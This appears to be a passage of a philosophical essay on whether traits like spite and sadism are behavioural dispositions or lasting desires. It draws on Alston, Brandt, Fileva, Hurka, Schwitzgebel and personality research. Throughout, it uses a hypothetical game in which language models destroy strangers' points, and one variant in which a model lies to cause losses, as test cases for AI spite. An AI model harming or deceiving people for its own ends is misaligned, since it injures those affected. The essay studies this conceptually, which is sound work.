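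Alston also explained other characteristics in terms of desires and beliefs. On his account, an attitude consists of such things as latent desires for the "weal or woe" of its object and beliefs that evaluate the object. Hostility to a group can then naturally be understood as lasting wishes for its members to suffer, combined with a belief that they are contemptible. Webber (2013), in *Character, Attitude and Disposition*, likewise argues that the psychology of attitudes describes many character traits well and that these traits are not dispositions to react to situations.

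### What evidence about consistency can settle

Alston was responding to the psychologist Walter Mischel, then the leading critic of traits, who cited evidence that people behave inconsistently. Alston argued that this evidence does little to settle whether we should describe people by their frequency dispositions or by their desires and beliefs. He considered three kinds of findings.

A questionnaire, direct observation and an inkblot test sometimes rank the same people differently on a trait. This shows only that they are not all good measures of the same thing. Different expressions of a trait also sometimes do not occur together. A study by Sears found that children who often sought attention were not especially likely to seek reassurance, although both count as expressions of dependency. Alston did not see this as a problem, because nobody expects a highly creative person to be equally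 creative in music, science and painting.

The evidence is more damaging when the same behaviour varies with the situation. If children who are aggressive at home are generally not aggressive on the playground, then children in general do not have a broad trait of behaving aggressively with other people. But a psychologist could replace this trait with two narrower ones, aggressiveness at home and aggressiveness at play, which are both still frequency dispositions. So even the most damaging finding shows only that some traits are too broad.

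It also doesn't undermine the idea of a *need* for aggression, since that idea doesn't imply any particular rate of aggressive acts. Alston thought a strong need would probably produce uneven behaviour, because people have much more reason to hold back in some situations than in others. A boy who longs to hit someone may do so at home but not in front of a teacher.

The first model's imagined drop from 30% to 3% with meal vouchers doesn't establish why its behavior changed. The model may have a narrow habit tied to the word "points", or it may want to hurt strangers just as much in both games but be more reluctant when someone would lose food.

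Alston thought that the choice between the two kinds of concept should depend on which theory of motivation best explains behaviour. On a stimulus-response theory, people learn an enormous number of habits, each of which automatically produces a type of response to a type of stimulus. If this theory were complete, a list of someone's habits would be the most basic description of their personality. On a purposive-cognitive theory, a regular pattern of behaviour itself needs explaining. A man may try to dominate every gathering because he always wants reassurance of his own worth, or because he wants reassurance on some occasions and on others fears what would happen if someone else took charge. His behaviour is equally regular either way, but the desires behind it are different.

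A person's behaviour can also come from both desire and habit. While writing his paper, Alston typed because he wanted to finish it, but he suspected that he stroked his beard between bursts of typing out of habit. He said he believed that desires and beliefs explain most of what is interesting in human behaviour, though he did not defend this belief in the paper. Some later evidence supports him. *Against Reductivist Character Realism* cites a 2012 study by McCabe and Fleeson, in which the goals people were pursuing at the moment predicted 50–75% of the variance in their "personality states", such as how extraverted they were being at the time. That is a large share, but the result doesn't show that people had the same goals for years.

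We can't assume that the purposive-cognitive theory is right for a language model. The model's 60 acts might be like Alston's typing or like his beard-stroking.

### Traits as lasting wants

According to Fileva's *Two Senses of “Why”*, Richard Brandt argued in 1970 that character traits are lasting desires and aversions, which lead to action when they combine with beliefs about how to satisfy them. On this view, being spiteful means having a lasting desire for other people to suffer or lose out.

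One attraction of this view is that it allows for traits that never show in conduct. Fileva's example is a secret racist, who never says or does anything racist. The view also distinguishes people who behave alike for different reasons. A man may constantly seek admiration because he is vain or because he has a debilitating sense of worthlessness. Fileva uses both examples against Ryle, whom she reads as reducing traits to behaviour. They are less effective against the broader view he also suggested, on which traits include tendencies to daydream and to feel. The secret racist presumably has racist thoughts, and the man who feels worthless presumably has different daydreams from the vain one.

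Brandt also rejected the view that traits are simply patterns in what someone has done. Altshuler (2016), in *Character, Will, and Agency*, adds that we have no reason to expect such a pattern to continue unless something else produced it. A lasting desire could have produced it.

Fileva raises two objections to Brandt. The first is that some enduring desires and aversions are not character traits. A man's forty-year terror of heights doesn't make him cowardly, and a daily urge to wash her hands doesn't make a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder "cleanly". The second is that one desire can lie behind several traits. Three people may all want dominance, yet one is aggressive, another passive-aggressive and another manipulative. If these are different traits, a trait must include both what someone wants and how she goes about getting it.

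That second objection matters for spite. Two people might equally want their neighbour to suffer, but one shouts at him while the other quietly reports him to the council. We would probably call both spiteful. So "spiteful" seems to fit Brandt's account better than "manipulative" does, because it describes a person's aim more than her method.

### Reasons, values and the rest of a character

Fileva proposes that traits explain things people do for reasons. If a sleepwalker rummages through his wife's files, we don't explain it by saying he is curious, though a curious man who was awake might do the same. The trait also depends on the kind of reason. Someone who gives his supervisor a birthday card might be kind or obsequious, depending on whether he wants to cheer her up or get promoted.

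Fileva also distinguishes asking what someone's reason for acting was from asking why he acted on that reason and not on another available one. Suppose that Abe finds a stranger's wallet with $200 in it and returns it. He had a reason to keep the money too, so we explain his choice by saying that he is honest. If he had found his own wallet and picked it up, we wouldn't need a trait to explain it, because leaving it there would have made no sense. In her view, people differ in which reasons they act on mainly because their values make different reasons stand out to them and lead them to act on those reasons.

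In the money game, the first model could have kept its 5 points and left the stranger alone. If it understood this and still treated the stranger's loss as a reason to act, we can sensibly ask why, and "because it is spiteful" might be an answer. If a quirk in the prompt's layout made it produce the word "destroy", it would be more like the sleepwalker, and no character trait would explain the loss, even though the same number of points would be gone.

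*Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (Kamtekar 2004) goes further in connecting traits with a person's other motivations. Situationists hold that circumstances explain much of the behaviour usually attributed to character. Kamtekar objects that their experiments test for isolated dispositions to behave in stereotypical ways, which have little to do with how people reason. In traditional virtue ethics, a person's character as a whole explains what she does. It is a more or less integrated set of motivations that includes her desires, her beliefs about the world, and her ultimate goals and values. When someone behaves inconsistently, this may be because her motivations conflict, not because she has no character.

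On this view we can't fully understand a wish to harm by studying it alone. A person who wants her rival to fail, but also wants to be fair and is ashamed of her envy, has a different character from someone with the same wish and no shame. But the phrase "more or less integrated" is vague. If conflicting motives can explain any inconsistency, we need some way to distinguish a badly integrated character from a collection of unrelated habits. A natural sign of a badly integrated character would be that the person responds to the conflict, for instance by hesitating, making excuses or looking for a compromise.

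### One act and its motive

These accounts treat character as something that lasts. Hurka (2006) explains in *Virtuous act, virtuous dispositions* that, for Aristotle, even a single virtuous act must have the right motive and "proceed from a firm and unchangeable character". Otherwise a man may do what a generous person would do, but his act is not generous. If the same rule applied to vices, someone who hurt a stranger out of a brief wish to hurt him would have acted spitefully only if the wish came from a settled character.

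Hurka thinks we don't ordinarily talk or judge in this way. If you see a man kick a dog, obviously for the pleasure of hurting it, you call the kick vicious without adding "on condition that he is disposed to give similar kicks in similar circumstances". If a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, a committee doesn't withhold his medal for bravery on the grounds that he may have been acting out of character, and Hurka thinks it would be obnoxious to do so.

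An Aristotelian could reply that we take such a striking act as sufficient evidence of a lasting trait. Hurka answers that, if so, we should also consider the person's behaviour at other times when judging whether this act was generous or vicious, and we don't. We even say "That was uncharacteristically generous of you", which would be contradictory on Aristotle's view.

Another reply is that an out-of-character act usually has a shallow motive. A man who has never helped a homeless person may help one now on a whim, or because of the look on her face, and a slight inconvenience would have stopped him. Hurka grants that this is often true but denies that it always is. A soldier who has been timid all his life can care enough about his comrades, just this once, to die for them. And a motive can last for years while staying weak, if the only motives that ever oppose it are weaker still. In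 any case, on this reply the lasting trait matters only as evidence of how strong the motive is when the person acts.

Hurka's cases still require a motive. If you learn that your friend gave $20 to a homeless woman only to impress you, you stop calling the gift generous. But you don't need to know whether your friend wanted to help anyone last year. So a motive can make an act generous or spiteful even if it doesn't last, and a single session of the money game is long enough for a spiteful act.

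Hurka seems right about acts, but he doesn't say that one such act makes someone a spiteful or generous *person*. On his view, a virtue is a disposition to perform virtuous acts and to have virtuous desires and feelings. Spite would correspondingly be a disposition to spiteful acts, desires and feelings. A person or model with that disposition would repeatedly wish to harm others, but each wish could end with the occasion that produced it.

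### Is a standing desire just another disposition?

A defender of the dispositional view of traits can object to Brandt and Alston that a standing desire is itself a disposition if it is a liability to form activated desires. Both sides would then agree that a trait is a disposition and disagree only about which one. Alston saw this difficulty and accepted that standing desires are dispositions. He even held that an activated desire is a disposition, because it is a readiness to acquire a tendency when the relevant belief comes to mind, which makes a latent desire a disposition to acquire a disposition.

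Alston still thought there was an important difference. A frequency disposition links things we can observe, either in the world or by introspection, while a latent desire is a disposition to enter a state we can only infer. But this is a difference in how we find out about traits, and it doesn't show that a standing desire is more than a disposition.

Christian Miller holds a similar view. According to *Against Reductivist Character Realism*, he thinks a trait is a cluster of dispositions to form certain beliefs and desires. If Krista is aggressive, her aggression consists in dispositions such as a readiness to believe that force will get her what she wants. The paper itself reverses the order of explanation, arguing that Krista forms these beliefs and desires *because* she is aggressive. On either view, she can be aggressive even when she has no wish to fight anyone.

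The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes the dispositional view furthest. In *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024), he argues that to desire something is just to have a set of dispositions to act, feel and think. If he wants his daughter to do well at school, he is disposed to encourage her, to feel disappointed if she fails, and to plan ways to help her. He compares this with being an extravert, which also means fitting a pattern closely enough.

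Schwitzgebel thinks that short and long desires both consist of dispositions and differ only in how long the dispositions last. If he wants a beer during a game, he is disposed to go to the fridge and would be disappointed to find it empty, and these dispositions vanish when he gets the beer. If he wants his fridge to be stocked with beer in general, similar dispositions last much longer. Many philosophers instead think that the two are different kinds of state, and that a short desire is a felt craving while a long one is a disposition. For Schwitzgebel, a craving may accompany a short desire, but it is at most one sign of it.

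Schwitzgebel also thinks that how a creature is built matters only insofar as it supports the right dispositions. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), he imagines aliens who gladly trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, plan how to get more of it, and enjoy imagining the praise they will receive at home. Ordinary people would say that these aliens value molybdenum over gold without knowing anything about their biology. By the same reasoning, a language model wouldn't need to store the sentence "hurt strangers" to want to hurt them. However, the aliens have feelings, and dispositions to feel are part of the pattern. A model that acted and planned in the right ways but felt nothing would fit only part of it, and Schwitzgebel allows that such mixed cases may have no plain yes-or-no answer.

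Not everyone accepts that desires are dispositions. *Whimsical Desires* argues that we can want things that no action could help to bring about, so wanting need not involve a disposition to act. This is a problem for purely behavioural accounts, but Schwitzgebel can say that someone with such a desire is still disposed to imagine the outcome and to feel pleased at the thought. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that stored representations explain psychological phenomena that dispositions do not. They mainly discuss belief, but they expect the right theory of belief to fit with theories of other attitudes. If they are right, a lasting desire would involve particular stored content, and finding the disposition would not be enough to show that the desire exists.

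### Being ready to want something

A disposition to form activated desires is not always a standing desire, even if every standing desire is such a disposition. Suppose a woman has never tasted an olive but would crave another as soon as she tried one. She is disposed to want olives, but she doesn't want them yet. Similarly, a man might be disposed to want to hurt his brother if his brother cheated him, but he has no standing desire to hurt him as long as they are on good terms.

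In both cases, the event would create the desire. When the man who has wanted his former business partner to fail for ten years reads the partner's name in a newspaper, the name only brings back a desire he already had. His desire also affects what he would do and feel on days when he isn't thinking about it. He would be reluctant to take a job that would help the partner's firm. If he heard that the firm had gone bankrupt, he would be pleased at once, without needing a new grievance.

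Suppose the first model really formed a wish to hurt the stranger in each of the 60 sessions. Under Alston's definition it would have a latent desire, since it is liable to form such wishes frequently. But the rules of the game might create the wish each time, just as the taste of an olive would create one in the woman. We can't tell from the count whether they did, because the model saw the same rules in every session.

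An experimenter could test whether the model favours strangers' losses before the game invites it to cause any. She could let it choose between two sets of rules, only one of which allows destruction, or ask it to divide a prize among strangers in a task without rivalry. If it kept choosing whatever left strangers worse off, it would be less plausible that the game creates the wish. These tests fit in a single session, so the model would not need to remember anything to pass them. Passing them would be stronger evidence of a standing desire than the original count, though a sceptic could still say that each new task creates its own wish.

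### Where the two views still differ

Once both sides accept dispositions, the remaining contrast is between a disposition to respond in a certain way and one organised around a goal. Ryle's example of vanity is already of the second kind, since his vain man does whatever *he thinks* will win admiration. The two kinds of disposition lead us to expect different things.

An agent with a goal can change its methods. Suppose the experimenter tells the first model that the "destroy" command is broken, but that it can make the stranger lose 50 points by lying to him about the rules. We should expect some lies if the model wants the stranger to lose points, but we have no reason to expect any if it only has a habit of choosing "destroy" in games like this. The experimenter could also tell the model that "destroy" now *gives* the stranger 50 points. A model that wanted to hurt him would stop using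 it. We could add lying to the list of responses that count as spiteful, but we could not have predicted it from the list, as we could from the desire.

A model can also have a goal that opposing tendencies usually outweigh. Suppose, to simplify, that a model destroys the points only when its tendency to harm is stronger than the tendency opposing it, with both rated from 1 to 10. The first model's tendency to harm is always 4, and its opposing tendency is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. It destroys the points when that number is 1, 2 or 3, which is 30% of the time. The second model's tendency to harm is always 8. Its opposing tendency is 9 or 10 in 98% of sessions and below 8 in the other 2%, so it destroys the points in only 2% of sessions. If a new system prompt fixes the opposing tendency at 6 in both models, the first never destroys the points and the second always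 does.

The original rates of 30% and 2% didn't show this, because they depended on the relative strength of the two tendencies, not on the strength of the tendency to harm alone. A suppressed desire also differs from the fragility of a packed glass. The glass does nothing towards breaking, whereas a person who suppresses a desire usually still feels some pressure from it. She may be disappointed, or act on the desire indirectly when she gets the chance. A model with a suppressed wish to harm might likewise refuse to destroy the points but give the stranger poor advice.

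Desires also explain single acts better than frequencies do. If you ask a colleague why Jill is frowning at you, it may help to hear that she frowns at everyone, because then the frown isn't personal. But as Fileva points out, Jill doesn't frown at you *because* she frowns at Paul, Sarah and the barista. In the same way, 59 other acts of destruction don't explain what the first model did in session 12. A desire for the stranger to lose points would explain it, if the model had that desire.

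An activated desire is enough for that explanation. A lasting desire can also explain why the person had the activated desire and acted on it. Altshuler notes that a desire and a belief do not fully explain this, since people have many desires they never act on and could often satisfy the same desire in several ways. If a man hides a tracking device among his partner's belongings, we may understand that he wants to know where she goes and still wonder why he wants to know so much. Learning that he is jealous helps, because it connects this act with his questions at breakfast and his dislike of her friends.

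The first model's wish could recur because the model has a lasting desire to harm, or because the same weights received the same prompt 200 times. The desire would explain more only if it also accounted for how the model responds to other prompts.

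## Do trait words and personality tests refer to motives?

If "spiteful" means something like "wishing to harm others", we would expect people to consider such wishes when they decide which acts to call spiteful. If it means only "often doing harmful things of a certain kind", we would expect them to consider mainly the acts. Psychologists have some evidence on this from asking people which acts are good examples of a trait and from studying personality questionnaires.

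### Why some acts seem typical of a trait

The act frequency approach in personality psychology treats a trait word as the name of a category of acts. The category has fuzzy boundaries, and some acts are better examples of it than others. Hiding a colleague's keys before her job interview, for instance, is a better example of spite than failing to wave to her. On this view, a spiteful person is roughly someone who performs many such acts over some period, which is close to Alston's idea of a frequency disposition.

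Hiding keys, voting against a good proposal and sending a tourist the wrong way have almost nothing in common as movements. One possible reason they belong to the same category is that they serve the same goal. Similarly, a tent, matches and insect repellent look nothing alike, but they are all things to take camping. In categories like this, the best example is often the one that serves the goal best, even if it is unusual. For example, the ideal diet food has no calories, although most diet foods have some.

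Read, Miller and Jones (1990), in *Goals in the conceptual coherence of social categories*, applied this idea to the categories we use for people and argued that goals are a large part of what makes these categories coherent. To test this on a trait, a researcher needs a list of acts, each rated on how good an example of the trait it is and how well it achieves the goal that goes with the trait. If the goal holds the category together, acts rated high on one should tend to be rated high on the other. David Buss, a leading proponent of the act frequency approach, supplied the behaviours and ratings for the study.

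Evidence of this kind supports the view that trait words have something to do with motives, but an act can achieve a goal that the person doesn't have. If a man's barbecue accidentally sets fire to his neighbour's shed, it harms the neighbour, but nobody would call it spiteful. A better test would keep the act the same and change the motive. Half of the raters could learn that the colleague hid the keys to make the woman miss her interview, and half that he hid them because he had discovered the interview was a scam. If only the first group called it spiteful, that would show that the raters' use of the word depends on the motive.

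The idea also suits some traits better than others. We can easily say what a helpful, competitive or spiteful person is trying to achieve, but a clumsy person isn't trying to achieve anything by dropping plates.

In *The Key Ingredients of Personality Traits*, Yang, Read and colleagues (2014) proposed that traits are built from situations, behaviours and explanations. In the first of seven studies, they found strong associations between these ingredients and all of the Big Five, the broad traits many psychologists use to describe personality. The Big Five are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards distress and worry) and openness to experience.

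On this view, the first model's rate of destruction is the behaviour, and the situation is a game in which the stranger has done no harm, but we still lack the explanation. The full description would be one of spite if the model wanted to hurt him, but not if it misread the rules. Not all explanations mention motives, though, so even if a trait word always implies an explanation, it may not always imply a desire.

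Goals may also help explain why some traits tend to occur together. Assertive people are often sociable, and a common explanation is that both traits come from extraversion. Wood, Gardner and Harms, in *How Functionalist and Process Approaches to Behavior Can Explain Trait Covariation*, describe an alternative in which traits occur together because they depend on some of the same goals, values, expectations and beliefs about one's abilities. For example, a woman who enjoys company and thinks she is good at talking has reason both to go to a party and to speak up there.

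This matters for the suggestion that the first model would look more spiteful if it also gave bad directions and wrote cruel references. A wish to harm strangers would explain all of these behaviours, but so would a belief, such as the belief that strangers are usually opponents who must not be allowed to win. If the behaviours occur together, they probably have a common source, but that source may not be a wish.

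### A word's meaning and the facts about its bearer

Studies of trait words can show what someone claims when she calls the first model spiteful, but we have to study the model to find out whether the claim is true. Similarly, when many people classed whales as fish, a study of how they used the word "fish" would have shown what they thought a fish was, but not whether whales have gills.

They could still settle part of the dispute. If people stopped calling an act spiteful once they learned that nobody wished any harm, it would be misleading to call a model spiteful just because it destroys points at a high rate. Someone could reasonably propose using the word for behavior alone, but she should say that she is changing its meaning.

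Ratings of single acts also do little to show whether a motive has to last, because people can judge an act by its motive without knowing what the person wanted last year, as in Hurka's examples. So this research is mainly evidence about whether trait words refer to motives at all, and much less about whether they refer to standing desires.

### What questionnaire items mention

Personality tests are another source of evidence about what trait words mean. Most are lists of statements, called items, and people rate how well each item describes them. An item might mention what someone does, feels, thinks or wants.

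Wilt and Revelle (2015), in *Affect, Behaviour, Cognition and Desire in the Big Five*, observe that psychologists define traits as abstractions that explain or summarise patterns of feeling, behaviour, thought and sometimes desire, but that personality tests have not reflected this definition. In their first study, they assessed how much of each kind of content the items for each trait had. They used the results to describe the make-up of the traits and to find items that mainly had one kind of content.

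The 50-item version of Lewis Goldberg's Big Five markers, a public questionnaire with ten items for each trait, clearly shows the differences between traits. The table below sorts the items by their plainest meaning. The count is rough, and another reader might well move an item or two.

| Trait | Items about conduct, out of ten | What most of the items are about |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 9 | Conduct, such as doing chores at once |
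| Extraversion | 7 | Conduct, such as starting conversations |
| Agreeableness | 3 | Feelings for other people and interest in them |
| Openness (here called intellect) | 1 | Thought, such as having a vivid imagination |
| Neuroticism | 0 | Feelings, such as getting upset easily |

In this questionnaire, the items for conscientiousness and extraversion are mostly about conduct, but someone could score at the top of the neuroticism scale just by often feeling worried and miserable, without doing anything. The first two scales fit the view that traits are simply tendencies to act. The neuroticism scale supports the broader dispositional view, which includes tendencies to think and feel.

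None of the 50 items contains the word "want", though a few come close, such as those about liking order or being interested in people. The Big Five may still have something to do with desires, because a questionnaire's items may only be convenient signs of what it measures. People who do their chores at once may do so because they want a tidy house, and it may be easier to ask them about the chores.

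Wilt and Revelle argue in their work on extraversion that behaviour should be analysed together with the demands of the situation and the person's feelings, interpretation of what is happening, and long-range goals and desires. A man running down the street could be late for a train, preparing for a race or getting away from a dog, and counting how often he runs wouldn't tell us which.

### Goals from moment to moment

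A more direct way to study motives is to ask people what they are trying to do while they are doing it. In experience sampling, participants answer short questions several times a day in daily life, so they don't have to sum up their character from memory.

McCabe and Fleeson (2012), in *What Is Extraversion For?*, used this method to find out whether people's goals explain when they act extraverted. Participants carried a handheld computer and made reports five times a day for ten days, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Insights Into Personality From Psychological Science*. Each report covered how extraverted they were being, which goals they were pursuing and how positive they felt.

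A selected set of 18 goals predicted 74% of the variance in how extraverted people were being. Variance measures how widely scores are spread around their average. If goals predicted all of it, you could work out exactly how extraverted a person was being from her goals at that moment.

The same person acted in a more extraverted way when she had certain goals, and people whose goals differed also differed in how extraverted they acted. People also felt better when pursuing these goals, and their extraverted behaviour accounted for part of that link.

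In *Are Traits Useful?* (2015), McCabe and Fleeson extended the work to conscientiousness. Over ten days, goals explained almost half of the variance in both extraverted and conscientious behaviour. Even for extraversion, that is much less than 74%. The share explained depends partly on which goals the researchers ask about and how much the participants' days vary, so neither number should be treated as a fixed fact about human nature.

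Percentages of variance are easy to misread, because a factor can matter a great deal and still account for a small share of the variance in single acts. In the invented money game, suppose each session is scored 1 if the model destroys the points and 0 if it doesn't. Over all 400 sessions, the average is 0.16 and the variance is 0.16 × 0.84, or about 0.134. Each model's average, 0.30 or 0.02, is 0.14 away from the overall average, so the difference between the models contributes 0.14², or about 0.020. That is only about 15% of the variance, even though the first model destroys points fifteen times as often as the second. The shares in the goal studies are very large by comparison.

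Such a large share might have more mundane explanations. The same person reports her goals and her behaviour at the same moment, and the two questions may overlap. Someone who says she is trying to meet people has already told us a lot about whether she is being talkative. She might also infer her goal from her behaviour. A guest who goes into a kitchen only to find a glass, then tells jokes there for an hour, may report that he was trying to have fun.

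McCabe and Fleeson therefore added an experiment and a study that used observers. When researchers gave participants goals that fit one end of a trait, their behaviour moved in that direction. This is better evidence that goals produce the behaviour, because the participants didn't choose the goals. But it also makes it harder to argue that lasting desires lie behind traits, since a person who acts in an extraverted way because a researcher told her to pursue a sociable goal may have had that goal for only a few minutes.

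A later study, *Why are you (un)conscientious?* (2022), followed 244 people for 15 days, again with five prompts a day, and gave them questionnaires before and after. It examined how goals related to conscientiousness relate to conscientious behaviour in the moment and to the trait itself. The researchers found both positive and negative associations within the same reports, but we can't tell from these associations alone whether the goal or the behaviour came first.

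The goals in these studies are activated desires. The results support Alston's belief that much of what people do is directed at goals, and count against treating extraverted behaviour as a mere habit. But they are weaker evidence for *standing* desires. A salesman and a lonely man may both spend the day trying to start conversations, but the salesman may lose that goal when he leaves the shop, while the lonely man still looks for someone to talk to on the bus.

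The differences between people are more suggestive, because a woman who has sociable goals far more often than another may have what Alston called a latent desire. But her surroundings may be producing the goals. It's hard to tell from ten days of reports whether she keeps looking for company or her job keeps providing it. It would help to see what she does when she is free to choose where to go.

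### Whole trait theory

These studies belong to a wider account of traits that Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015) set out in full in *Whole trait theory*. On their account, a trait has a descriptive part and an explanatory part, which are separate but joined.

The descriptive part is a density distribution of states. A state is how extraverted, careful or kind someone is being over a short period. Suppose that on fifty occasions a man rates how extraverted he is being, from 1 to 7, and we chart how often he gives each rating. A talkative man might give mostly 5s and 6s, with some 2s at the library and the dentist. The centre of this distribution shows how extraverted he usually is, and its width shows how much he varies.

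This allows for the inconsistency that led Mischel to criticise traits. Two people's charts can overlap a lot, so the person who is quieter on average is sometimes the livelier of the two, but their averages still differ reliably. Questionnaire scores predict people's average behaviour over many days, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

The explanatory part is whatever produces the distribution. Fleeson and Jayawickreme propose that it consists of social-cognitive mechanisms, including people's goals, expectations and interpretations of situations. ISSID, a society for research on individual differences, summarizes Fleeson's view with the example of someone who is quiet in a lecture because he wants to take in information, and outgoing when he runs a meeting because he wants to influence people. In this sense, his traits are tools for getting what he wants.

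Whole trait theory therefore doesn't quite take either side in the dispute between dispositions and desires. Its descriptive part is very close to a frequency disposition, but improves on it by keeping the whole spread of behaviour as well as the average. The explanatory part has to last in some way, or the distribution wouldn't be stable. But what lasts might equally be a desire for revenge or a habit of reading silence as contempt, which is not a desire.

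The descriptive part of the theory applies easily to the first model. Its distribution has only two values, 0 in 70% of sessions and 1 in 30%. The distribution could have a more detailed shape if the game let the model destroy any number of points. To apply the explanatory part, we would need to know what happens in the model between reading the rules and choosing, and the theory gives no reason to assume that this will involve a goal.

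### The items on spite and sadism

The Big Five tests rarely refer directly to desires, but tests for spite and sadism do so more often. Most items on Marcus and colleagues' Spitefulness Scale describe conduct and its purpose. One is about being willing to take a punch if someone the person dislikes would receive two, and another is about paying to see a disliked classmate fail an exam. Without the purpose, the first item would describe only a willingness to take a punch, which isn't spite.

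A few items, such as the one about dawdling at a shop counter, don't state the purpose, but we understand it anyway. A man who slowed down because he had dropped his coins would misunderstand the item if he agreed with it. Other items are about pleasure. Sorting these items into conduct, feeling, thought and desire works badly because many combine an act with the wish behind it.

Many of the items are also hypothetical. People say what they *would* do if they had the chance, so someone can get a high score without ever having hurt anyone. That fits the view that a person can have a trait without ever having shown it. But a high score doesn't show that she has wanted to hurt anyone for years, since she could form the wish only when she imagines the exam or the neighbour. The repeated references to people one dislikes do suggest something more lasting, because dislike usually continues from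 one meeting to the next. Most of these items aren't about a wish to harm a complete stranger, as in the money game.

The Short Sadistic Impulse Scale, which O'Meara, Davies and Hammond published in 2011, has ten items. About half mention enjoyment or excitement at hurting people. One is about fantasies of hurting people, and another about wanting to hurt them when angry. The rest are mainly about conduct, such as having humiliated others "to keep them in line".

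That last item is an odd sign of sadism. A sergeant who humiliates recruits to keep order may not enjoy it, and may not even want them to suffer, if he would happily use a gentler method that worked as well. The narrow definition of sadism requires enjoyment, so agreeing with this item isn't enough to make someone a sadist. The item may still be useful in a test if people who enjoy cruelty also tend to agree with it. So we can't infer the definition of a trait from the items used to test for it.

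### Does cruelty without pleasure count?

Many of the sadism items mention pleasure, so we might expect people to consider whether someone enjoyed doing harm when they judge him. Gromet, Goodwin and Goodman (2016) studied judgements of immorality and evil in *Pleasure From Another's Pain*, and found that people judge someone more harshly when he enjoys another person's suffering.

This shows that pleasure affects people's judgments, but not that they require it. A man who tortures prisoners with complete indifference might seem less evil than one who laughs while doing it, but still very evil. "Evil" and "sadistic" may also differ in whether they imply pleasure. It sounds natural to call a man evil even if he took no pleasure in what he did, but stranger to call him a sadist, at least unless he wanted people to suffer for some other reason.

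An experimenter could test whether "sadistic" means enjoying others' suffering or just seeking it by using a story about a nurse who withholds a painkiller. In one version, she enjoys the patient's pain. In another, she feels nothing but wants him to suffer, and in a third she only wants to sell the drug. Readers would rate how well the words "cruel", "sadistic" and "evil" describe her. If they called the unfeeling nurse sadistic as readily as the one who enjoys his pain, that would be good support for the broad sense, in which seeking suffering is enough. If they called her cruel but not sadistic, that would favour the narrow sense, which requires enjoyment. In either case, her wish for him to suffer could last for only one shift.

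## Which traits need a memory of the past?

A nurse can enjoy a patient's pain without remembering any earlier patients. If she woke with no memory of her life but still knew how to do her job, she could withhold a painkiller for the same reason and enjoy the result just as much. A nurse who withholds it in revenge, because the patient once ruined her sister, does need to know about the past, but she doesn't need to remember it, since a colleague could have told her five minutes earlier. A grudge has to last longer than the time it takes to give one injection.

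"Memory" covers several abilities. Episodic memory is memory of events one lived through, such as a particular morning at school. Semantic memory is knowledge of facts, including facts about oneself, such as the name of one's school. A woman may have forgotten every lesson she had there and still know which school she went to. So a trait that requires knowledge of the past may not require episodic memory.

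### What an act needs from the past

We can sort traits by asking whether someone's action could still be a full example of the trait if she lost all memory of past events just before acting, but kept her skills, general knowledge and inclinations.

A person can clearly be rude without remembering the past. A man who pushes to the front of a queue is being rude even if he can't remember ever standing in one. Cruelty and spite towards a stranger don't require such memories either, because the victim, the harm and the motive can all be present within a few minutes. A readiness to do such things again can also last in someone who has forgotten every earlier occasion.

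Vengefulness needs more, because revenge has to be a response to an injury. Suppose a man wakes in hospital with no memory of the crash that put him there. His brother tells him that the other driver was drunk, and when the man gets home he slashes the driver's tyres. This is revenge, although he doesn't remember the injury, and it would still be revenge if the brother had lied and the driver was sober. The act requires a belief that someone wronged him, and another person can give him that belief on the spot. Gratitude works in much the same way.

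Loyalty to a friend requires a real history with them. Suppose a woman who has lost her memory hears that she has stood by her friend Anna for ten years, and she then defends Anna against an accusation. If the story is true, this may be one more loyal act. If it is false and she has never met Anna, her defence may be generous or gullible, but it isn't loyal. A long-held grudge also requires a real history. A man who believes a false report that he has hated Tom since 2015 may start hating Tom today, but he hasn't held a grudge all that time.

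| Trait | How much conduct can fully show it | What it needs from the past |
|---|---|---|
| Rudeness, cruelty, spite towards a stranger | One act | Nothing beyond what anyone needs to understand the situation |
| Vengefulness, gratitude | One act | A belief about what someone did, which may be false |
| Steadfastness | A course of action kept up under pressure | An earlier part of the same course |
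| Loyalty, holding a grudge | A period during which the attachment or hostility could have lapsed | A real and continuing relation to a particular target |

The same trait word can cover cases in different rows. Being honest about the price of a car requires no memory of the past, but an honest person also keeps her promises, and to do that she has to know what she promised.

A climber can be steadfast for just an afternoon, and a language model can be steadfast within one conversation if it gives the same honest answer to a user's tenth complaint as to the first. So whether a trait can be present within a single episode depends partly on how long the episode is.

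Conduct over time does not always require memory of that time. A vegetarian who lost her memory of events might go on refusing meat because the thought of eating it still repelled her, and after ten years we could fairly call her steadfast. Loyalty to a particular person, say Anna, requires more, namely the ability to identify her again and to go on caring about her in particular.

### Where spite and sadism fall

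If the first model's 60 acts of destruction were spiteful, the spite was of a kind that doesn't require a memory of the past, so the model could have had it without any record of earlier sessions.

But people also use "spiteful" for conduct that depends on the past. The definition from Macé and colleagues includes vengefulness, which requires a belief about what the target did. Several statements on the Spitefulness Scale concern people the respondent already dislikes. And someone who says that a divorced couple have become spiteful usually means that each has been spiteful toward the other for some time.

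A small change to the money game would separate these cases. Suppose a player called Robin destroys 50 of the model's points in session 12 and comes back in session 13. If the prompt leaves out session 12, a stateless model will treat Robin like any other player called Robin. If the prompt includes what Robin did, the model may destroy Robin's points in return, which would be some evidence of vengefulness. It wouldn't be evidence of a grudge, because someone with a grudge wouldn't need the reminder. A model that destroys Robin's points in both versions, and does the same to players who never harmed it just as often, may be spiteful towards strangers without being vengeful.

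Sadism in the narrow sense, like rudeness and cruelty, doesn't require a memory of the past. The sadist enjoys the victim's suffering as it happens or while looking forward to it. The noise-blast study by Buckels and colleagues, for example, needed only one laboratory session. Tormenting the same victim for twenty years is much worse than doing it for one evening, but the first evening could already have been sadistic.

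The requirement of enjoyment therefore concerns the present, so giving a language model a perfect record of its past would not help it meet that requirement.

### Zare's three conditions for character

On this classification, only some traits need a past. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) argues more generally that character as a whole is spread over time. Zare accepts that language models contain representations of emotion concepts that affect what they do, but argues that a system needs three things beyond these representations to have a character, which Zare defines as a stable, integrated organisation of emotional dispositions that we can judge as virtuous, vicious or neutral.

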